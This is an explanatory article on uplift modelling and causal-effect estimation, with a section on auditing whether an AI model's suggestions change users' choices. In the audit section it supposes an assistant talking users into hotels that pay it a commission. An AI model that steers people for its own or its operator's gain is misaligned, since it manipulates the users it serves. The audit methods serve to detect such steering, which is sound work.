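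A rule called honesty keeps a student's own outcome out of the calculation of that student's weight. Without it, the trees could group students by lucky outcomes, and the estimated effects could then reflect that luck.

Honest forests have good theoretical guarantees in very large samples, but Athey and colleagues warn against relying on those guarantees at realistic sample sizes. If a student has few close matches, the forest averages over dissimilar students, and that student's estimate moves towards the overall effect. If the true effect is nearly the same for everyone, random error can still make the estimates differ between students.

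### Doubly robust learners

A doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, starts from the two-model estimate and uses the observed outcomes to correct it. For each user it calculates

ψ = μ1(x) − μ0(x) + T(Y − μ1(x))/e − (1−T)(Y − μ0(x))/(1−e)

and then fits a final model to ψ. The last two terms measure how far the predictions missed, weighted in the same way as the transformed outcome.

In segment A, the two models predicted that 58% of users would choose the product with treatment and 59% without it, an uplift of −1 point. Treated users chose it 2 points more often than predicted, and control users 2 points less often. The corrections therefore add 2 + 2 points on average, which raises the estimate to the true uplift of 3 points. "Doubly robust" means that the average is right if either the outcome models or the treatment probabilities are right. In a randomised trial the analyst knows the treatment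 probabilities, e, so poor outcome models make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Analysts usually fit the outcome models on other users' data, so that the outcomes used to correct the predictions aren't the ones used to fit the models.

The method can fail badly when software has to estimate e and its estimates are near 0 or 1, because the formula divides by them. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) tested estimators on a standard dataset with real characteristics and simulated outcomes, so the true effects were known. Average outcomes in the dataset's ten versions were between 2 and 41, but in one run the DR-learner's typical error exceeded 150,000.

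### Checking estimates nobody can observe

An analyst can check predicted uplifts only for groups, and needs randomised data that played no part in fitting the model.

The basic check is uplift by decile. The analyst ranks the held-out users by predicted uplift, cuts the ranking into ten equal groups and subtracts the control rate from the treated rate in each group. If the model works, the top groups show more uplift than the bottom ones. Surry and Radcliffe caution in *Quality measures for uplift models* (2011) that the uncertainty is often too great to distinguish any decile from the average, so analysts must use fifths or even thirds. Athey and colleagues used quarters. In the 2018 trial, the effect among the students with the lowest predictions was about 7 points smaller than among the rest.

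The Qini curve combines these comparisons. It shows how many extra choices a company would gain by making the offer to the top 10% of the ranking, the top 20%, and so on up to everyone. For the two segments, the curve has these points:

| Share of users who get the offer | Extra choices, ranked by uplift | Extra choices, random order | Extra choices, ranked by acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
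| 50% | 200 | 115 | 30 |
| 100% | 230 | 230 | 230 |

The Qini coefficient is the area between a model's curve and the line for random order. It is 42.5 for the ranking by uplift, which means that this ranking produces an average of 42.5 more choices than random order across all possible cut-offs. It is −42.5 for the ranking by acceptance. If the users at the bottom of the ranking are mostly sleeping dogs, the curve peaks before 100% and then falls. Software packages scale the area differently, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

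The Qini coefficient depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that predicted uplifts of 23 points for segment A and 40 for segment B would score as well as one that predicted 3 and 20. That doesn't matter to a company with a fixed number of offers to make, but it does to one deciding whether an offer is worth its cost, and to anyone who wants to know how much the offer influenced customers.

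A good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate estimates either. *Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments* (2025) found in simulations that models that ranked better on a measure similar to Qini tended to estimate effects more accurately. Li found a moderate relationship between Qini and accuracy in two families of datasets, but essentially none in the family where the DR-learner broke down. In one dataset from that family, the DR-learner had the best Qini score of all the models and the worst accuracy. Li could not explain why Qini was related to accuracy in the other two families but not in this one. The outcomes in these tests were continuous, like spending.

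Calibration tests whether the predicted differences in uplift are the right size. Athey and colleagues used a regression whose slope would be 1 if they were, and 0 if the predictions were pure noise. Their slopes ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, so where the forest predicted a 10-point difference between two groups of students, the real difference was typically about 6 to 8 points.

### Recent comparisons of estimators

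*A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) compared four estimators on records of almost 14 million people from the advertising company Criteo. Criteo had shown advertisements to a random 85% of them, and the outcome was whether they visited the advertiser's website.

| Estimator | Qini coefficient |
|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.376 |
| X-learner | 0.362 |
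| T-learner (two models) | 0.350 |
| Causal forest | 0.252 |

The 20% of people whom the S-learner ranked highest accounted for 78% of the extra visits. Singh suggests that the pull towards zero helped it, since visits were rare and individual estimates noisy. But the top three scores are close, and Singh gives no margins of error for them. The forest's last place is weak evidence against it because it used only about 280,000 records, while the others trained on 11 million. Even with 280,000 records, the forest's 95% confidence interval for uplift included zero for 98% of people.

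Li compared twelve estimators across seven families of datasets, and none came first in every family. Simple estimators did best in the four marketing trials. But Li cut three of those trials to 10,000 records each and did limited tuning, which may have disadvantaged complex methods such as the DR-learner. When Li ran the estimators on 10,000 records of the Criteo data and again on 100,000, the two rankings were unrelated. A company choosing an estimator would learn more by testing the options on a held-out part of its own trial than from either study.

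### When an ordinary outcome model targets better

Uplift is a small difference between two noisy quantities, while an ordinary model predicts only one. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that the ordinary model can therefore be better at choosing whom to target, even though it does not estimate uplift.

They tested this on the Criteo data, using conversions (such as purchases) as the outcome. They trained a causal tree on both groups to predict uplift, and an ordinary decision tree on only the people who had not seen the advertisement, less than a sixth of the data, to predict who would convert without seeing it. The ordinary tree identified the people whom the advertisement influenced at least as well as the causal tree did, however many people they targeted. People who were more likely to convert without the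 advertisement were also more influenced by it, and the pattern in conversions was much easier to detect than the pattern in uplift. Both models were single trees, so the test doesn't show that an outcome model would beat a well-tuned forest.

Fernández-Loría and Provost give three conditions that favour outcome models:

- Outcomes and effects are correlated, so that the likeliest buyers are also the most responsive.
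- Outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, because the effects are small or one of the groups is.
- The company only needs to rank people, and has no use for the size of the effect.

In the two-segment example, the first condition fails, because the segment with the higher acceptance rate responds less.

Radcliffe and Surry agree that uplift models aren't always profitable, and they found smaller benefits in retail, where the biggest spenders often respond most to mailings. They also suggest that the uplift multiplied by the number of people in each group should be at least 500. At US Bank's uplift of about 0.2 points, that requires 250,000 people in each group. The two-segment trial, with an average uplift of 11.5 points and 2,000 people in each group, reaches only 230. The trial is large enough to compare two segments chosen in advance, but by this rule it is too small to search dozens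 of characteristics for the users who respond most.

The New York trial shows how hard it is to guess which outcomes go with large effects. Athey and colleagues found that sending reminders first to the students least likely to apply worked very poorly, even though those students seem to need them most. Starting with the students most likely to apply worked well, and starting with those whose chances were intermediate worked best. In the two-segment example, by contrast, the better target is the segment with the lower baseline rate.

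They got the best results by combining the two kinds of model. They first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, which is relatively easy, and then used the trial to estimate how the reminder's effect varied with that chance. Using their preferred policy to choose half the students for reminders would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with about 68% for the causal forest and 50% for a random half. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) develops a similar idea for companies that want to refine existing predictive scores with experimental data. Fernández-Loría and Provost recommend randomised experiments to evaluate all targeting rules, including those based on ordinary outcome models.

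## How can the same methods audit an assistant's suggestions?

A marketer estimates uplift to decide who should get an offer. An auditor at the company, a regulator or a university estimates it to find out where an assistant changes people's choices and by how much. Both can use the same data and estimators, but the auditor needs more than a good ranking by uplift. To report that suggestions caused a tenth of all hotel bookings, for example, the auditor needs an accurate estimate of the effect's size and has to count the people whom the suggestions discouraged from booking.

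A marketer would see a large uplift, such as the guesthouse's 45 points, as a reason to promote the guesthouse more, while an auditor would see it as a reason to look more closely. The assistant may have told people about a hotel that suits them, or talked them into one that pays the assistant a commission.

### The audit step by step

1. The assistant forms its suggestion as usual. The system logs the option, the exact wording, its position in the answer and the assistant's confidence that the user will choose it.
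2. The system decides at random whether to show the suggestion, and logs the probability it used.
3. If the suggestion loses the draw, the system removes it from the answer but keeps the log entry, as in the ghost-ad method.
4. The system records the same outcome over the same period for shown and withheld suggestions, such as whether the user books the hotel within seven days.
5. The analyst estimates uplift overall, and then by user group, topic, wording and whose interest the option serves.

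The outcome in step 4 has to include bookings made by any route. If it includes only bookings made through the assistant's link, no bookings are counted for users who never saw the link, so the baseline is zero and the assistant gets credit for every booking counted.

The probability in step 2 matters because companies may not want to withhold all suggestions equally often. Suppose an assistant makes suggestions to two groups of 1,000 users, and each suggestion raises the chance of a booking by 10 points. In the first group, the chance rises from 50% to 60%, and the system shows 90% of the suggestions. In the second group, the chance rises from 10% to 20%, and the system shows half of them. If the analyst pools the groups, 46% of users who saw a suggestion book, compared with 17% of those who didn't, so the uplift appears to be 29 points. Weighting corrects the estimate to 10 points by dividing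 each user's outcome by the probability that the system would do what it did for that user, whether it showed the suggestion or withheld it. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* uses this weighting and assumes that the system records the probabilities. It also caps the weights, because a withheld suggestion that had only a 1% chance of being withheld would otherwise count 100 times. An audit can't measure the effect of suggestions that the system always shows, such as safety warnings.

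Breaking the results down by group can reveal effects that don't show up in the average. On one retailer's site, recommendations gave the biggest boost to popular products with many links from other products, while less popular products sold worse, according to a University of Florida account of research by Kumar. But an analyst who checks 20 groups should expect about one to differ "significantly" by chance, so it is best to choose the groups in advance or confirm the findings on fresh data. For finer breakdowns, the analyst can use the CATE estimators from marketing.

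To find out whose interest the suggestions serve, the auditor also needs to know how often the assistant makes each kind. Suppose an assistant suggests hotels that pay it a commission in 3,000 conversations and other hotels in 1,000. If both kinds of suggestion are equally persuasive, with an uplift of 20 points, they cause 600 bookings at the commission-paying hotels and 200 at the others.

### Checking choices against the assistant's confidence

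An auditor can use the audit log to test whether an assistant predicts choices or causes them. Before the random draw, the assistant estimates the probability that the user will choose the option if it is suggested. The auditor groups suggestions by this estimate and plots two curves against it, p1 from the suggestions that users saw and p0 from the withheld ones. The table gives invented figures for two topics.

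| Assistant's confidence | Restaurants: p1 | Restaurants: p0 | Gap (points) | Travel insurance: p1 | Travel insurance: p0 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 12% | 8 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 9 | 40% | 11% | 29 |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 8 | 60% | 12% | 48 |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 6 | 80% | 12% | 68 |

The assistant's confidence matches p1 exactly for both topics, so accuracy after launch would not distinguish them. For restaurants, p0 rises with confidence about as fast as p1. The assistant can predict where people are likely to eat anyway, and its suggestions add only 6 to 9 percentage points. For travel insurance, p0 barely changes with confidence, so confidence barely predicts who would buy unprompted, though it is a good predictor of who will buy when the assistant suggests it. At 80% confidence, the attributable fraction is 7.5% for restaurants and 85%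 for insurance.

p0 and the gap can both increase as confidence increases. In the Criteo advertising data, for example, the people most likely to convert without an advertisement were also the most influenced by seeing one. The auditor should therefore use the slope of p0 to measure anticipation and the gap to measure influence, rather than treat them as alternatives.

With 1,000 shown and 1,000 withheld suggestions at each confidence level, the standard error of each gap is about 2 points. That is precise enough to show that the restaurant suggestions have an effect, but not to show that the effect is smaller at 80% confidence than at 40%. If the company withheld only 200 of the 2,000 suggestions at each level, the standard error would approach 4 points.

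A gap that widens with confidence, as it does for insurance, has at least two possible explanations. The assistant may be good at recognising people who are open to buying insurance, or it may push harder when it is confident, writing "you should definitely get this" instead of "you could consider this". The curves look the same in both cases, so the auditor has to vary the wording independently of confidence.

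### Option, wording and position

*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lists among the field's basic assumptions that a treatment comes in one version. In recommender research, the treatment is usually whether the system recommends an item to a user. The assumption works fairly well when every recommendation is a picture in the same kind of box, but an assistant that writes free text may never phrase a suggestion the same way twice. The audit still gives a valid average effect over the versions the assistant wrote, but it doesn't show which part of a suggestion had the effect.

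To find out which part of a suggestion affects users' choices, the auditor can randomise the option, its wording and its position separately. After the assistant draws up a shortlist, three independent random draws determine which of two nearly equal options it suggests, whether it describes that option neutrally or endorses it, and whether the option comes first or third in the answer. That makes eight versions, but the auditor doesn't need eight times as many users, because every user contributes to the estimate for every factor.

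Here are invented figures for the guesthouse, which 15 of 100 users book when the assistant doesn't mention it.

| Bookings per 100 users | Listed third | Listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 33 | 41 |
| Endorsement | 46 | 60 |

A neutral mention in third place adds 18 bookings. The endorsement adds another 13 in third place or 19 in first place. Moving up to first place adds 8 with neutral wording and 14 with an endorsement. Because the endorsement and the move each add more when combined with the other, there is no single correct way to divide up the 45 extra bookings. An auditor can report both figures for the endorsement, 13 and 19, or their average of 16.

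The wordings should contain the same facts. If the endorsement also mentions a quiet courtyard, users who book may be responding to new information rather than to the assistant's approval.

If the wording wasn't randomised, the auditor can still sort the logged suggestions into strongly and mildly worded ones. Comparing shown with withheld suggestions within each set is valid, because the assistant wrote the text before the draw. But if the uplift is 30 points for strongly worded suggestions and 10 for mild ones, the wording may not explain the 20-point difference, since the assistant may use strong wording for options or users where any suggestion would have had a large effect.

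Comparing an assistant's suggestions with a random draw between equally suitable options helps show whose interest the suggestions serve. If the assistant rates two hotels as equally suitable for a user but, when free to choose, suggests the commission-paying one far more than half the time, something other than suitability is influencing its choice.

### Recommenders that aim for uplift

Recommender researchers began to use uplift to choose what to recommend, and had to solve many of the same measurement problems. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the reason for using uplift with two drinks. A shopper has a 95% chance of buying bottled water if the system recommends it and a 90% chance if it doesn't. For an energy drink, the chances are 50% and 20%. A conventional recommender would pick the water because the shopper is more likely to buy it,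 while one that aims for uplift would pick the energy drink because recommending it raises the chance of a purchase by 30 percentage points instead of 5.

Bodapati's early model, from 2008, separated becoming aware of a product from being satisfied with it. According to Xu and colleagues, it learned from purchases that followed a recommendation and from purchases customers made on their own, and it chose the products for which a recommendation would add the most expected purchases. Bonner and Vasile later trained two linked models, one for outcomes with recommendations and one for outcomes without them. Their *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation* (2019) starts from the observation that companies commonly use recommendations to change what users would naturally do, while the standard training method rewards consistency with past behaviour.

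These models still learned to predict purchases, and researchers subtracted one prediction from another afterwards. In *Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders*, Sato, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained a model for uplift directly. They sorted past pairs of user and item by whether the shop had recommended the item and whether the user had bought it. A conventional model treats every purchase as a success, but theirs did so only if the shop had recommended the item. It treated a purchase without a recommendation as a failure, because a recommendation can't add a purchase that happens anyway. A recommendation might have sold some of the items that were neither recommended nor bought, so the model counted these as successes with a probability that the researchers tuned.

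The table gives results from *Optimization and Explanation of Recommenders to Increase the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2020) for two versions of the same kind of model on a retailer's data, with 30 recommended items per user.

| | Trained to predict purchases | Trained for uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed items that users bought | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Estimated uplift | 5.0 points | 19.0 points |
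| Estimated uplift, adjusted for which items the retailer promoted | 2.5 points | 8.2 points |

The share bought can be lower than the uplift because the share covers all 30 items, while the uplift is the purchase rate of the listed items that the retailer had promoted minus the rate of the listed items it had not.

The ranking of the two models depends on the measure, but the sizes of these uplifts are uncertain. The "recommendations" were products featured in the retailer's weekly mailer, and they weren't chosen at random. If the retailer featured products when demand for them was already high, the estimates include some purchases that the mailer didn't cause. The adjustment is meant to correct for this, and it more than halves both estimates, so the problem is probably substantial. Sato and colleagues left a comparison with live experiments for future work.

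Sato's later paper, *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, compares models on partly simulated data, where the true effects are known. In one dataset, users chose 18.7% of the items recommended by a conventional model and 13.6% of those recommended by a model designed for causal effect. But the conventional model's recommendations raised the probability of a choice by only 3.0 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the other model's. In a second dataset, users chose 31% of the items that one conventional model recommended, but they would have chosen about 50% of them without the recommendations, so the average effect was −19 points.

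The same paper describes a way to compare two versions of a system, which an auditor could use to check whether an update has made an assistant more influential. Each version draws up a list of items for every user, and the system shows the user a random selection from the two lists combined. For each version, the analyst compares the listed items that the user saw with those the user didn't see. Like other designs that randomise items within each user, this needs fewer users than an ordinary A/B test.

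### Spotify's holdback experiment

In August 2026, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues at Spotify reported a large live test of these ideas in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*. They wanted to stop recommending content to people who would find it anyway, such as a fan who checks an artist's new releases every week. Spotify already withheld a small random share of recommendations from its Home page as part of its routine experiments, a holdout it calls a holdback.

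Spotify's existing model was a neural network trained only on recommendations that users had seen. The researchers gave it a second output, or "head". One head predicts p1, the probability that the user streams the content after seeing the recommendation, and the other predicts p0, the probability of a stream when Spotify withholds the recommendation. Shown recommendations train only the first head and withheld ones train only the second, but both groups train the layers the heads share. The training formula averages the errors within each group before adding them, so the small holdback counts as much as the far larger set of shown recommendations.

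Subtracting p0 from p1 measures the recommendation's effect only if both cover the same length of time. Spotify counted a stream after a shown recommendation only if it happened within minutes or hours, but it counted streams in the holdback for two days, because people take longer to find content by themselves. Suppose 20% of users stream an album within an hour of seeing it recommended, another 10% do so later in the two days, and 25% of users in the holdback stream it within two days. Using Spotify's time windows gives 20 − 25 = −5 points, as if the recommendation had put people off, while counting both groups over two days gives 30 − 25 = +5 points.

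In another mismatch, the holdback data came from recommendations that Spotify's servers had selected, while the rest came from recommendations that appeared on users' screens. The two counts differ by about 30%, partly because of delays. An auditor can avoid both problems by counting everyone's streams over the same two days, starting when the server selects the suggestion. The short window is supposed to isolate streams that the recommendation plausibly caused, but the random holdback already does that.

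Vlontzos and colleagues kept the two scores separate and showed a recommendation only if both of these conditions held:

p1 ≥ θ1 and p0 ≤ θ0

The company chooses the thresholds θ1 and θ0. With θ1 at 40% and θ0 at 60%, it would recommend the energy drink and leave out the bottled water. Lowering θ0 reduces the number of recommendations, as the paper's formula makes clear, although its text states the opposite. The rule only approximates uplift. Under it, the company would show an item with a p1 of 50% and a p0 of 45% but reject one with a p1 of 95% and a p0 of 61%, even though the second has a far larger uplift if both rates cover the same period.

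The test ran for two weeks on millions of users, split into three groups. One kept the existing model, another got the new model with only the p1 threshold, and the third got the new model with both thresholds. The main comparison was between the last two groups, which differed only in the p0 threshold.

| Effect of adding the p0 threshold | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown per user | −7.1% | −7.2% to −6.9% |
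| Time spent on recommended content | −0.37% | −0.86% to +0.21% |

So Spotify could drop about one recommendation in 14 with little or no loss of listening. The interval includes both zero and a loss of almost 0.9%, which could matter to a company of Spotify's size. Even that loss would be small compared with the 7.1% cut in recommendations, so the dropped recommendations had probably been adding little listening.

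Vlontzos and colleagues also conclude that about 93% of the existing model's recommendations are incremental, meaning that users would not have discovered the content without them. The experiment doesn't support this figure, because the researchers set the thresholds to meet targets for reducing the number of recommendations. If they had aimed for a 20% cut, they would have concluded by the same reasoning that 80% of recommendations were incremental. The 7.1% cut also comes from comparing two versions of the new model, not from the existing model that the claim is about.

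A deeper problem is that passing the p0 threshold doesn't make a recommendation effective. Suppose Spotify shows 1,000 recommendations. Users ignore 800, and the other 200 are followed by a stream, but 50 of those streams would have happened anyway. The recommendations caused 150 streams, so 15% of them were incremental in the usual sense. If the rule removed the 70 recommendations with the highest p0, all of the remaining 930 would count as incremental by the researchers' reasoning, including the ignored ones. A recommendation can cause a stream only if a stream follows it, so 93% of recommendations can have caused streams only if at least 93% were followed by one.

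The new model, with its second head, also made better-calibrated predictions of p1 than the existing model, especially at high probabilities. The researchers suggest that learning from the holdback forced the model to distinguish liking the content from responding to the recommendation. The extra training data might also explain some of the improvement. If predictions of p1 and p0 are both well calibrated and cover the same period, an auditor could use them as the two curves of the confidence test for every kind of user.

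### Performative power

An auditor may also want one number for how much a company can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = sup over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the user's behaviour under the company's current system, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the company took action f, such as changing its ranking. "Dist" measures how far apart the two are, and "sup" takes the largest average distance among the actions available to the company. Performative power therefore measures how much a company could change users' behaviour, rather than the effect of a particular suggestion, which is what uplift measures.

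The average distance also counts opposite effects that cancel out in the uplift. Suppose suggesting the guesthouse to 100 users persuades 47 of them to book and puts off 2 who would have booked. The uplift is 45 points, but the average distance is 0.49 because the suggestion changed 49 people's choices. A randomised trial can't reveal that 49, but the average distance is never smaller than the uplift, so any measured uplift gives a lower bound on performative power.

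Hardt and colleagues use this to reinterpret a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who estimated the effect of position from cases where small differences in ranking scores decided which advertisement came first. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display to a base of 0.0233, an increase of 21%. If what one person sees doesn't affect what others click on, the search company's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.0048. It could be much greater, since the company can do more than swap two advertisements. An auditor could get a similar bound for an assistant by randomly swapping the first two options in its answers.

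A company's performative power, P, also limits what it can gain from steering. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data. Then a model fitted to existing behaviour will have a loss after deployment at most 4LP higher than that of the best model the company could choose by anticipating its effect on users. When P is close to zero, the company gains almost nothing from steering. In the paper's theoretical models, personalisation increases a company's performative power, and competition can reduce it to zero.

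Hardt and colleagues stress that evidence of power doesn't establish harm without further argument. They see the measure as a way to flag markets that deserve investigation. A single average can also hide a small group of users whom the assistant influences heavily, so the breakdown by group is still needed.

### Using the results to target people

If an auditor can use a model to find the users an assistant influences most, a company can use the same model to choose whom to target. Software for this is readily available. Intuit's *UpliftRecommender* chooses the items where a recommendation makes the biggest difference, and its documentation says it helps its users avoid "preaching to the choir".

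The recommender that Sato and colleagues trained for uplift illustrates what such targeting favours. The conventional model tended to recommend popular products, while the uplift model recommended impulse purchases such as pasta sauce and heat-and-serve meals. Shoppers may welcome these reminders, but the model would have recommended the same products whether or not shoppers were glad of them later. Likewise, recommending the energy drink instead of the water sells more drinks, but the calculation doesn't measure whether the shopper is better off.

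Such models can also rank people by how easily they are influenced. Sato estimated how strongly the retailer's promotions influenced different households, on a scale internal to the model. The estimate was 0.42 for households with incomes of 25,000 to 49,000 and 0.13 for those above 150,000. It was also higher for people over 35. These figures come from purchase records, not an experiment, so they may partly reflect differences in what the households would have bought anyway. But a company could use them for targeting even if they were only roughly right.

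An auditor can limit this risk by reporting effects for broad groups and deleting individual users' scores. The audit requires accurate averages, not the individual scores that would show a company whom to target. Companies that run their own audits could also keep the results from the teams that train the assistant. However, a company that already has a holdout can build the targeting model without an audit.

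## Can we tell whether one particular choice was caused by a suggestion?

Usually we can't tell, even with a perfect experiment. An experiment on the guesthouse shows that 60 of 100 users book it with the suggestion and 15 of 100 without it. But it doesn't show whether the users who would book without the suggestion would also book with it. They may all want that guesthouse and book it either way, or some may like finding places for themselves and lose interest once an assistant recommends one. The experiment measures p1 and p0 on different people, so it doesn't show what the same person would do in each case.

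Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the example of a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%.

Knowing more about a user helps, but the CATE is still an average. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of patients with the same CATE of 0.6. A drug helps 80% of the first group and harms 20%, while it helps 60% of the second group and does nothing for the rest. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) shows that the effect on an individual need not even have the same sign as the CATE.

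### The range of possible answers

The two rates do set limits. Let b be the share of users who would book either way. All the other users who book with the suggestion do so because of it, and all the others who would book without it are people it puts off:

created = p1 − b

suppressed = p0 − b

The share b can't be larger than p1 or p0, because these users belong to both groups. It can't be smaller than p1 + p0 − 1 either. For the conference hotel, 60% book with the suggestion and 57% without it, which adds up to 117%, so at least 17% must book either way. Putting the largest and smallest possible b into the first equation gives

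max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ created ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Dividing by p1 gives the range for the share of accepted suggestions that caused the choice. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

| Per 100 users | Guesthouse | Conference hotel |
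|---|---|---|
| Book with the suggestion | 60 | 60 |
| Book without it | 15 | 57 |
| Book either way | 0 to 15 | 17 to 57 |
| Bookings created | 45 to 60 | 3 to 43 |
| Bookings suppressed | 0 to 15 | 0 to 40 |
| Probability of necessity | 75% to 100% | 5% to 72% |

The uplift gives us only the difference between the number of bookings a suggestion creates and the number it suppresses. The conference hotel's 3 points could mean that the suggestion creates 3 bookings and suppresses none, or that it creates 43 and suppresses 40. A small uplift is therefore weak evidence that a suggestion has little influence. A larger experiment wouldn't settle which is true, because every value in these ranges is compatible with the same two booking rates. Sampling error widens the ranges further.

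Even a wide range can settle some questions. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held an exposure responsible for a person's illness if it more than doubles the risk. If there is no confounding, doubling the risk means the probability of necessity is at least one half. The guesthouse suggestion quadruples the booking rate, so if we know only that a user saw it and booked, the suggestion was more likely than not the cause. We can't say whether the same is true of the conference hotel suggestion.

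### Assuming that nobody is put off

The range narrows to a single number if we assume that the suggestion never deters anyone from booking, an assumption called monotonicity. Everyone who would book without the suggestion then also books with it, so b equals p0 and the probability of necessity equals the attributable fraction, which is 75% for the guesthouse and 5% for the conference hotel. Without monotonicity, these figures are only the lower ends of the ranges. Tian and Pearl consider "attributable fraction" a misnomer because the ratio measures attribution only under causal assumptions that people rarely state.

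Monotonicity here means that a suggestion never puts anyone off the suggested option. Some customers, whom marketers call sleeping dogs, violate the same assumption about marketing because they would buy if left alone but not if contacted. An assistant's users could violate it too. Someone who suspects that a suggestion is an advertisement may reject a guesthouse they would otherwise have chosen. *Counting Defiers* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) discusses a similar worry about paying smokers to quit. Payment can weaken people's own motivation, so some who would have quit without it may carry on smoking.

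A suggestion can also take the place of another option. Suppose the analyst counts bookings at any hotel, and the assistant can name only one hotel in its answer. If it names the guesthouse, it leaves out the chain hotel, and a user who would have booked the chain hotel may book nothing.

### Narrowing the range with user characteristics

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how to get the tightest range that the measured characteristics allow. The analyst calculates the limits separately for each kind of user and averages them. Kallus does this for the share of people whom a treatment harms, but the same method works for created choices:

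E[max(0, τ(x))] ≤ created ≤ E[min(p1(x), 1 − p0(x))]

Here p1(x) and p0(x) are the two booking rates among users with characteristics x. Suppose the assistant knows which users are attending the conference.

| | Attending (60 users) | Not attending (40 users) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book with the suggestion | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Book without it | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| Bookings created | 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 to 6 |

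The probability of necessity now lies between 5% and 10%, rather than between 5% and 72%. We know exactly how many bookings the suggestion created among people not attending, because none of them books without it. Kallus proves that an exact answer for the whole population requires similar certainty about what practically every kind of user would do in at least one of the two cases, with the suggestion or without it, but few real characteristics predict choices that well.

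Users' characteristics can also raise the lower limit and prove that monotonicity is false. Suppose instead that half the users are new, and that the suggestion raises their booking rate from 50% to 66% but lowers the other half's rate from 64% to 54%. The overall rates are still 57% without the suggestion and 60% with it, but the suggestion must create at least 8 bookings per 100 users and prevent at least 5. At least 13% of accepted suggestions therefore created the booking, so the attributable fraction of 5% is too low.

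Kallus found such evidence in data from a French experiment that compared standard benefits for unemployed people with public and private job counselling. The outcome was whether people found work within six months. When the analysis left out personal characteristics, the data were compatible with nobody being harmed by switching from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. When it included them, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, although the characteristics were not very informative.

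### Adding assumptions or more data

A weaker assumption than monotonicity is that the two outcomes are not negatively correlated, meaning that people who would book without the suggestion are at least as likely as others to book with it. Wu and colleagues consider this generally mild in practice, since the same traits usually affect both outcomes. It limits suppressed bookings to p0(1 − p1), so the probability of necessity can't exceed 1 − p0. The range becomes 75% to 85% for the guesthouse and 5% to 43% for the conference hotel. The assumption would fail if the people keenest on a hotel were also the ones most annoyed by a recommendation.

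Several experiments with different baseline rates can give an exact answer. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, assume that people who would not choose an option unprompted respond to the treatment at the same rate in every experiment, and so do people who would. For a suggestion, this means

p1 = (1 − p0) × r0 + p0 × r1

where r0 is the share who book with the suggestion among those who wouldn't book without it, and r1 is the same share among those who would. Suppose the guesthouse experiment is repeated in a busier season, when 40% book without the suggestion and 70% with it. Solving the two equations gives r0 = 54% and r1 = 94%. In the original season, the suggestion then creates 45.9 bookings per 100 users and suppresses 0.9, so the probability of necessity is 76.5%.

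With three or more experiments, the analyst can partly test the assumption, because if it holds, all the pairs of p0 and p1 should lie on one straight line. But the assumption could easily fail if busy-season visitors book for different reasons than other visitors. Randomly splitting one experiment in two doesn't help, because both halves have the same baseline. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) notes that the method doesn't require separate datasets, so groups of users with different baselines might work instead, if the assumption holds across them.

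We can also learn from what happens when people decide for themselves. In one of Mueller and Pearl's invented examples, 49% of men survive in a trial if they get a drug and 21% if they don't. Among men who choose whether to take it, 70% survive. That is 49 points more than without the drug, so the drug must save at least 49% of men. It can save no more than 49%, because only 49% survive when everyone takes it. The trial's net gain is 28 points, so the drug must also kill 21%. If monotonicity held, the survival rate under free choice would lie between the two trial rates, but 70% is above both.

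An auditor could similarly combine a holdout with records of users who decide whether to ask for suggestions. This requires that both sets of users come from the same population and that a suggestion has the same effect whether or not the user asked for it. The second condition is doubtful, because people who ask for advice may be more willing to follow it.

The random assignment itself also provides a little evidence. Christy and Kowalski imagine six smokers, three of whom are offered payment to quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. If the offer stops nobody from quitting, and the six as a group would quit at the observed rates with and without it, 8 of the 20 possible assignments would produce this result. If the offer makes four people quit and stops two from quitting, 12 of the 20 would. The second explanation fits better, but Christy and Kowalski call such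 evidence weak.

### Whether decisions need the answer

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, argue that doctors can choose treatments by comparing average outcomes, which experiments measure. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they reply to Mueller and Pearl that the two ways of analysing harm always agree. A company deciding whether to keep a suggestion can often rely on averages too. But a user who wants to know whether the assistant caused a past booking is asking how what they chose after the suggestion compares with what they would have chosen without it.

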